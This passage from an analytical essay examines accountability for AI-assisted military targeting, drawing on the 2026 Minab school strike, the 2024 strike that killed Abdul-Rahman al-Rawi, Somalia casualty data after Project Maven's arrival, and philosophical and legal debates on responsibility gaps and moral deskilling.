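| A copy of the officer's screen | Whether a warning was visible |
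| Times at which the officer opened and closed each item | Whether the officer had time to read the evidence |
| Reasons, in the officer's own words | What the officer believed |
| Overridden warnings, with names | Who knew of a doubt |
| The weapon's log and video | Whether the weapon went where people sent it |
| The final assessment | Whether the decision turned out to be wrong |

A force can test such a record by replaying it. A technician from outside the unit loads the same version of the program, gives it the same inputs and checks that it returns the same score. A language model may produce different answers to the same question, so the force also has to save the question and the answer.

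Limited storage is a weak reason to keep less data. If each record took up 10 gigabytes, the records for all 13,000 targets that US forces struck in the first weeks of the Iran war would need 130 terabytes, which fits on a handful of large disks. Secrecy and a lack of candour are more serious problems. Officers who expect every logged action to be used in a court martial may write as little as they can. A force could promise not to punish honest mistakes that people report promptly, as some civil aviation authorities do, but it can't extend that promise to recklessness without denying victims justice.

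### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab during lessons. The local prosecutor's final count is 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had been killed.

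Accounts also differ on whether two or three missiles struck the school. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents, and the next missile hit that room.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter, as Livingstone reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). A wall separating them appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. But the DIA's data still labelled the building as military, and officers at US Central Command used those data to create the coordinates for the strike, according to preliminary findings reported by The New York Times (2026) in March.

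The error was about a decade old, and people had several chances to catch it.

| Step | What a person could have done | What apparently happened |
|---|---|---|
| Upkeep of the database | Enter the change of use | An analyst noticed it in 2019 and recorded it in a tool that did not feed the main database |
| Target development | Act on warnings that the data were out of date | Senior commanders bypassed the warnings |
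| Verification | Compare the entry with recent imagery | Nobody seems to have done so, for reasons that remain unclear |
| Legal review | Ask how old the evidence was | The outdated label would have hidden the problem from a lawyer who relied on it |
| Last review, 24 to 48 hours before | Request a computer comparison of old and new images | It is unclear whether anyone asked |
| After the first missile | Look at the result before the next one hit | It is unclear whether anyone could |

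The analyst's note comes from a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarised. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays the accounts of three CNN sources, who said the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed repeated warnings to verify the old intelligence. According to the CNN text on KEYT, two of the sources said commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the last review.

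Lack of time is a poor explanation for the error, because the target was a fixed building on a list that planners had kept for years. If comparing old and new images took 15 minutes per target, 32 analysts could have checked 1,000 targets in one eight-hour day. The New York Times reports that the DIA and the agency that supplies satellite imagery have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts at military commands. Just Security places the likely failure in phase 2, target development, and says that using years-old data on such a target is hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target.

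### What is known about AI's part at Minab

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources likewise blamed people who had compiled the target lists. They thought a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school, and that AI probably would not have missed it.

By September the account had changed. Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that Pentagon investigators had found excessive trust in AI, old intelligence and late updates to imagery. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from China's state broadcaster CCTV, cites US officials who said that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven Smart System, replied that the company was not responsible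 for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

These accounts are compatible. The wrong label predated the software, but staff may have skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it. However, CNN reported that a platform did warn that data were old. The staff who used Maven may never have seen those warnings, or senior officers may have overruled staff who did. A force can prevent stale data from going unnoticed by naming the person or program that must detect it, then putting an old entry into a practice database to test whether they do.

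The public accounts do not establish whether software ranked or proposed the school as a target, whether a language model summarised its file, or how many people misunderstood what Maven did. The Pentagon's report could answer some of these questions. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported on 15 October that the department would hold the report until after the 3 November elections. It appears not to have been released by early December.

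The assessment also stalled. CNN reported that analysts finished the first two stages within a week and found that the United States was responsible, but by early July nobody had ordered the third. Central Command restricted access to interviews with those involved, although the lessons could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. A US official said that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage, and that the command needed more time because the failures went back years. This may explain why the department did not publish its conclusions, but not why it could not pass on an urgent warning about old data. In July lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

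### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

At Minab, investigators could at least ask what the software did, whereas in an earlier case the military said it had no way of knowing whether software was involved.

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few metres away. That month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that machine-learning algorithms had helped identify the targets. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, connected Moore's statement to al-Rawi's death.

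The Pentagon admitted one civilian death from the strikes in a review it released in 2025. Its letter to al-Rawi's brother, dated January 2025, offered condolences but did not explain the strike or mention any procedure for holding someone accountable. The brother says the family received no payment from the US military, which declined to comment.

A military spokesperson first said that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. Both statements can be true, but only if the first is very weak evidence that AI was not used. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and says that they have not examined the technology used to choose targets, and an investigation that does not cover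 it is unlikely to find signs of AI.

The United States has therefore accepted that it killed al-Rawi, but not that AI was used. The evidence for AI's involvement is a general statement about that night's targets. Even if Maven picked out the car, it may have identified the target correctly, and the fault may lie with whoever estimated the harm to bystanders or watched the scene before impact. A record of the model's output and the officer's screen would show whether the model or a person made the error.

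The American agency that runs much of Maven's computer vision has since created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. The disclosure will help the next investigator if it stays with the strike file and if someone also records whether the approving officer used the product.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, researchers have compared time periods instead. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis by Airwars and The Intercept, compares the two years before and after Maven reached Somalia in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the numbers, and the third row below adds a calculation.

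| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths rose more than threefold, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. By this estimate, about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the additional strikes and about 19 from a higher toll per strike. Chance alone could easily produce the change in the last row, which amounts to about nine strikes before and 31 or more after.

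Other changes make it impossible to attribute the rise in deaths to Maven, since each could have increased deaths without it. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Previously, forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also came to use private contractors more.

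Maven may also have had little influence at first, since the analysts in Somalia soon stopped using its error-prone early version. But it was meant to find more targets faster, so it may have contributed to the later rise in strikes. If it did, anyone who adjusted for the number of strikes would remove part of the effect they wanted to measure.

Comparing Somalia with a similar country where the rules loosened but Maven was not introduced could help separate these causes. If deaths there also tripled, the software would probably explain little of the rise in Somalia. Knowing which strikes used Maven would allow a better comparison, with other strikes from the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. Even then, commanders might have used Maven for the harder cases, which would make it look more dangerous than it was.

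Shabibi acknowledges most of these limits and says there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That conclusion is sound. The figures do not show that AI killed more civilians, but they also do not support Palantir's statement, in its reply to the investigation, that its technology is critical to protecting civilians.

### The responsibility gap

Suppose the records are complete but the machine behaved in a way nobody could have foreseen. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that traditional rules cannot assign responsibility in such a case. We hold makers and users responsible for a machine because they can know and control what it does. If the machine learns from experience and changes its own behaviour, they may be unable to do either, so it would be unfair to blame them.

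Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons in 2007 by asking who could be held responsible for a war crime committed by a fully autonomous weapon. The programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong people. The commander did not choose the target and could not have predicted it. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow holds that fighting justly requires someone who can be held responsible for deaths, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

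A common reply is that commanders who release a weapon without knowing how it will behave are to blame because they risk other people's lives. This is convincing if the risk was unreasonable, as when a force skips testing and sends the weapon into a town. It doesn't settle the case in which everyone tested carefully, set tight limits and was unlucky. In that case, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) think the important question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. If the risk was low enough and fairly distributed, the death may be a tragedy for which nobody deserves blame, as with some failures of well-built bridges.

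Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) proposed instead that a senior officer agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machine does. The officer would then have a strong reason to demand tests and narrow limits. But the agreement gives the officer no control once the weapon is flying, and punishing someone for an event they could not prevent seems unjust.

The responsibility gap Matthias described is probably rare with today's decision-support systems. People choose the thresholds, decide how old data may be and set the pace of approval, and those choices can be judged even when a model's score is hard to explain. At Minab the known errors were an outdated label, an unconnected database and ignored warnings, which can all be explained without a theory of learning machines. Missing records and unpublished reports create a more ordinary gap, in which someone was at fault but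 outsiders cannot establish who.

### The operator who absorbs the blame

People may also blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human operator with limited control takes the blame for an automated system's failure. This protects the system and the people behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. After both, public accounts stressed human error more than the confusing systems people had to manage.

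The recommended reprimand for the Patriot's tactical director in 2003 fits this description well, because commanders had set up the system so that an order to get ready launched a missile. But an operator who had clear evidence, enough time and a working stop button can be justly blamed for failing to use them.

Experiments suggest that the public assigns blame partly according to how autonomous the machine was. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments that varied a system's autonomy, using a representative sample of Americans. When a mistake killed civilians, respondents blamed the drone operator less as the machine's autonomy increased. Their personal trust in the operator also fell, while trust in the system's reliability hardly changed.

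This counts against a simple version of Elish's argument, in which people always blame the nearest person. But her concern is with operators who have formal control but little in practice. Respondents who read that a person made the decision have no reason to suspect that the person had 20 seconds and a misleading screen. The results also hint at an unwelcome incentive. If autonomy reduces the blame on operators, a crew that wants to protect itself may prefer to let the machine decide. Unless blame for commanders or developers rises correspondingly, everyone may end up less answerable.

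### What criminal law can reach

A court needs more than a harmful outcome and an identified person to assign responsibility. Just Security's analysis of the Minab school strike distinguishes a breach of international humanitarian law from a war crime. The school was a civilian object, so attacking it was on its face a breach of the rule of distinction. The United States, however, regards an attack as lawful if those responsible reasonably and in good faith believed the target was military. Failing to take feasible steps to verify the target would be a separate breach.

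A war crime requires a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, to which the United States is not a party, makes it a crime to attack civilian objects "intentionally". Just Security considered a conviction unlikely on the facts then known, because no one in the chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. But in September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and said that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department did not consider the report credible.

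Criminal responsibility depends largely on recklessness, which means being aware of a serious risk and taking it anyway. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the 2003 case of General Stanislav Galić that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the International Criminal Court has generally read its own statute more narrowly. CNN's report of bypassed warnings, which came after Just Security's analysis, matters because it suggests that commanders knew some of their data were dangerously old. Prosecutors would still have to show that the commanders realised civilians might be in the buildings on the list.

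Command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes by their subordinates. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders can be liable if they knew or "should have known" of the crime. Civilian superiors must have known of it or consciously disregarded clear information about it, and Just Security describes this stricter test as the one for commanders. Even the broader test may not help with AI, because a program is not a subordinate who can commit a crime, and if no subordinate intended to attack civilians, there may be no crime for which the commander could answer.

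Military discipline is more promising. American service members commit an offence if they wilfully or negligently fail to perform a duty they knew or should have known about. Prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. But the offence applies only to service members, so it does not cover a contractor's engineer or a civilian analyst.

### What the state owes

A state is legally responsible for an unlawful attack by its own forces even if it blames a machine or no individual is guilty, so there is no responsibility gap at the state level. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, which binds the United States, a state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. The UN text of September 2026 also keeps responsibility with people and states.

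Enforcement is the weak point because a bereaved family can rarely bring a foreign army before a court, and the army may call any payment a gesture of sympathy. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) proposes that states should pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even when no person has committed a crime. This would help families like al-Rawi's if the attack was unlawful and they could prove who carried it out. It might also encourage better testing, since the state would bear the cost of errors. But a rich state could pay and change nothing, so compensation is no substitute for an investigation. Just Security argues that customary law already requires one when there is a credible allegation of a serious violation.

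### One error and four people

Advocates of sustained human involvement expect it to make people accountable because it ties decisions to named people. A hypothetical case shows when this works. Suppose a program scores buildings by how closely they resemble enemy command posts. It gives a water-pumping station 91 out of 100 because of its generator, radio mast and regular truck visits. A missile strike on the station kills six workers and cuts off a town's water.

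| Person | What they did | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Mentioned the problem deep in the manual | One in five pumping stations in tests scored above 90 | Put a warning beside the score |
| Analyst | Typed "may be a water facility" in a comment box and passed on the file | Pipes were visible in the picture | Held the file until someone checked |
| Approver | Approved the strike after 90 seconds | The score and one picture, but not the comment | Sent the file back for more evidence |
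| Commander | Ordered a pace that left 90 seconds per target | An audit had found that comments did not reach approvers | Slowed the pace or had the screen fixed |

If only the approval form survives, the approver appears to be the only person responsible. Full records show that the commander bears the most responsibility, because the commander knew that doubts were getting lost and kept up the pace anyway. The approver is at fault for accepting so little evidence, but the orders made that likely. The analyst noticed the problem and should have stopped the file, assuming analysts had the authority. The developer was honest, but put the information where hardly anyone would look.

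The verdict would change if one fact were different. An approver who had read the comment and had ten minutes to act on it would be chiefly to blame, as would a developer who had concealed the test results. The tracing condition requires investigators to find roughly this kind of person, someone who understood both the system and their own role in its effects.

If four people could each have prevented the strike and negligently failed to, all four may be seriously at fault. The involvement of others does not necessarily reduce each person's responsibility. In practice, though, they are harder to hold responsible when each can say that somebody else was supposed to check and no record shows otherwise.

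The kind of involvement matters too. If the force adds a lawyer and a second approver who see the same screen for the same 90 seconds, the file carries two more names, but the chance that someone notices the pipes hardly rises. If the force instead has the approver discuss doubtful files with the analyst, the approver is likely to hear about the possible water facility. The error is then easier to prevent, and it is fair to blame the approver if they ignore the doubt.

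People who learn more about a strike can be blamed for more, so a cautious officer may decide not to ask questions. Rules should therefore treat failing to ask an obvious question as a fault in itself. They should also protect an officer who asks questions and delays a strike, because otherwise it would still be safer for the officer to stay silent.

Human involvement alone does not guarantee accountability, as Minab shows. Many officers had a duty to verify the data, yet by September the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility. People can be held accountable when their decisions can be identified, but someone with authority has to investigate those decisions and publish the findings.

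### Whether decision aids weaken moral restraint

People want humans involved in strikes so that someone can be held responsible afterwards, but also because they hope a person will hesitate before killing. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2013 that soldiers acquire good moral judgement through practice, and that handing decisions to machines could deprive them of that practice. She calls the resulting loss of skill moral deskilling. An officer who has spent three years approving targets nominated by software may still know the rule on proportionality but have little experience of weighing the lives of a family against the military value of destroying an enemy radio.

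Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz (2023) make a related argument about autonomous weapons in *Crimes of Dispassion*. They fear that systematic killing, which treats people as data points, wears down the restraint of those who carry it out. The Israeli officer who said the machine's coldness "made it easier" described a similar effect from a decision aid. But one person's testimony cannot establish how common this is, or whether the software, grief or orders had the greatest effect.

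The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that human restraint is less dependable than such critics assume, because fear, anger and the wish for revenge lead soldiers to commit crimes. In a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, which Arkin cites, fewer than half of the soldiers and Marines agreed that all non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. A machine without those emotions might behave better. This is a stronger argument for replacing soldiers than for giving them decision aids, because a program that ranks targets doesn't remove an officer's wish for revenge and gives the officer more targets.

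The experiment with Israeli personnel gives critics of the deskilling argument some support, since participants were less willing to approve strikes when they believed the intelligence came from software. But Vallor is concerned with habits that weaken over years, which a one-time survey cannot detect. Researchers could look for this loss by giving officers difficult cases at the start and end of a tour and comparing those who had used decision aids with those who had built their files by hand.

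Vallor does not think the loss is inevitable, and has written about "upskilling", in which technology helps people exercise better judgement. In the pumping-station case, a program could have shown the approver how many people drank the water and prompted the approver to assess how much losing the command post would hurt the enemy. The approver would then have practised the judgement that the law requires, provided the commander allowed more than 90 seconds for it.
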